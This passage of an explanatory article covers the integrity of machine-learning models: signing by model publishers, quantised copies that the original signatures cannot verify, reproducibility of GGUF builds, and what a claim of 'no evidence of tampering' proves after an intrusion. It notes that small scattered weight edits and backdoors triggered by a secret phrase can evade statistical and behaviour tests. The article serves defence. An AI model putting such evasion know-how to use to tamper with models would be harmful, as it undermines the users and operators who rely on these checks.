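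Anyone checking which data a model was trained on still has to trust whoever made the record. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) explains that current methods have no efficient way to cryptographically tie a signed statement about training data to the resulting model. Sharif notes in a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that Sigstore's signatures on model files don't cover training data, and that two common formats for documenting a model's origins provide no cryptographic verification.

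The Coalition for Secure AI treats every such record as a claim. Users decide which publishers to believe, and can stop believing one that makes a false claim. This is a reasonable way to handle deliberate lies, but a company that doesn't know its data has been altered can sign a false statement in good faith.

### Who signs models

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its model catalogue, since March 2025. NGC is also where its instructions tell users to download the certificate for checking the signature. An intruder who controlled NGC could replace the model, signature and certificate together, but a user who had saved the certificate earlier would notice the change.

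IBM signs models in its Granite family through Sigstore and tells users which IBM identity the signature must match. IBM still calls the feature experimental and warns that changes to it may break existing set-ups.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. It automatically signs each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity. Publishers would need no extra step, which removes the main reason not to sign. Automatic signing would protect against changes after the upload and against fake accounts, but someone who took over a publisher's account could still get a valid signature by uploading a file. HiddenLayer, which helped write the standard, says Kaggle is "actively adopting" it, whereas OpenSSF describes an experiment.

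Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that the site marks a commit as "Verified" if its signature matches a public key on the user's account. An unsigned commit has no label, and many genuine commits have none either, so a missing label would not show that a commit came from a thief. A thief who had taken over the owner's login session might also be able to add a new key in the account settings and sign commits that the site would mark as "Verified".

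Fewer companies seem to check model signatures than publish them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that publishers have begun signing models but that checking them as servers download them "remains manual". Red Hat, which sells software for running company servers, includes a component that automatically adds the check to programs the customer has marked. Without automatic checks, staff must remember to run a command, and a server that starts itself at night will load whatever it receives.

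### The compressed copies that people run

A publisher's signature may not cover the file a user runs. Many people use *quantised* models, which store each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Someone other than the publisher usually makes the quantised copy. Its files differ from the originals, so the original signature can't verify them.

The person who made the copy could sign it, but the signature would show only who made the copy. A dishonest person could alter the model during conversion and still give the result a valid signature. To check the conversion independently, a user would have to repeat it and get an identical file.

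*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined whether this is possible. In August 2026, Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantised models, and excluded two that had no weights. The original weights and other source material were available for 148 of the remaining 198. But none of the 198 recorded the full build environment, which includes the compiler, the processor type and the settings for decimal arithmetic, and the format has no place to record it. Only 19 stated which release of the conversion software they used.

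These details matter because quantisation searches for the best scale for each small block of weights. Compilers can round the intermediate results slightly differently, which sometimes changes the scale and therefore the stored file. As a result, two people can convert the same model and get different hashes even if neither has tampered with it.

Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate files from four of the repositories. Using only the published information, they could reproduce none of the files in a widely used 4-bit format. When they supplied two missing details, an arithmetic setting and the exact recipe for each part of the model, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. One compiler setting also gave identical results on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality, but it isn't the default. The obstacle is mostly poor record-keeping, which publishers could fix. By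 comparison, after about a decade of work, volunteers can reproduce more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux.

Statistical checks are a weak substitute for an exact match. Liu and Tsai found that scattered changes could pass for normal differences between builds if they affected no more than about 0.2% of the weights, which is about 14 million in a model with seven billion. Their test completely missed a targeted edit to the part of the model that represents words.

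### Scans and behaviour tests

A signed model can still be dangerous, because its publisher may have signed a malicious file without knowing it. Scanning can catch some malicious code, and a company can also refuse unsafe formats, but neither measure detects altered weights. The Coalition for Secure AI gives a ban on Pickle as an example of a rule to apply alongside the signature check.

Behaviour tests can catch some tampering that scans miss, especially when the owner has an older copy to compare against. Suppose Larkfield runs a saved copy and the live model on the same thousand letters. If the two are supposed to be the same version, their answers should match apart from tiny numerical differences. A cluster of changed answers about one repair firm would be strong evidence of tampering.

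The comparison is harder to interpret when Larkfield has retrained the model, since many answers will change for good reasons. Someone would have to think of grouping the changes by repair firm.

Tests can't rule out a change in behaviour that only a secret phrase triggers, as the poisoning experiments showed. A match with a hash recorded before the theft is better evidence that the model is unchanged, because the hash covers every weight, including those that affect behaviour nobody thought to test.

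### What "no evidence of tampering" requires

After an intrusion, a company often announces that it found no evidence of tampering. This can be true because nobody changed anything, or because the company could not have detected a change. The statement's value depends on what the company could compare its models and data against.

| What the company has | What it can conclude |
|---|---|
| Logs that the intruder could have edited | The surviving logs show no tampering |
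| Complete write logs that the intruder could not reach | Nobody changed a file by the routes that the logs cover |
| Hashes from before the intrusion, stored elsewhere, and a new check of every file | The files that match have not changed |
| Clean backups from before the intrusion | What changed in the files that don't match, and what to restore |

The write logs have to cover every way to change a file. A platform might record commits made through its website but not changes made directly in the underlying storage, so an intruder with stolen cloud credentials could alter a file there without appearing in the commit history. The logs also have to begin before the intruder gained access, which may be weeks before anyone noticed.

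Independent hashes can reveal changes missing from the logs because checking them doesn't require knowing how the intruder made the changes. But they work only for files that should have stayed the same. A dataset that users update every day won't match last month's hash even if nobody tampered with it. For files that changed during the intrusion, the company has to ask each owner whether the change was theirs.

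Signatures can give a hub some of these independent hashes. If publishers signed their models before the intrusion with keys that the hub doesn't hold, anyone can check whether the files still match the signatures. Users who saved copies or recorded hashes can compare the files against those. The hub then doesn't have to rely entirely on its own records, which the intruder may have reached.

Backups need protection too, because they may contain the altered files if the intruder's credentials could write to them. A backup that automatically copies each new version will overwrite the clean copy with an altered one unless the company keeps older versions. It needs to keep those versions for at least as long as an intrusion might go unnoticed.

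In July 2026, Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models and said its own software was "verified clean", but it didn't explain what it had compared in either case. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much stronger the second finding was. A more useful statement would give the number of files checked, the date of the hashes, where the company had stored them, and any files it could not check.

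Larkfield could easily meet this standard for its sorting model because it has only one dataset and a 300-megabyte set of weights. It could keep all versions in a separate account, where its everyday credentials can't be used to change them. A hub with millions of repositories can't ask every owner about every commit, and for many files "no evidence" may be the most it can honestly report.
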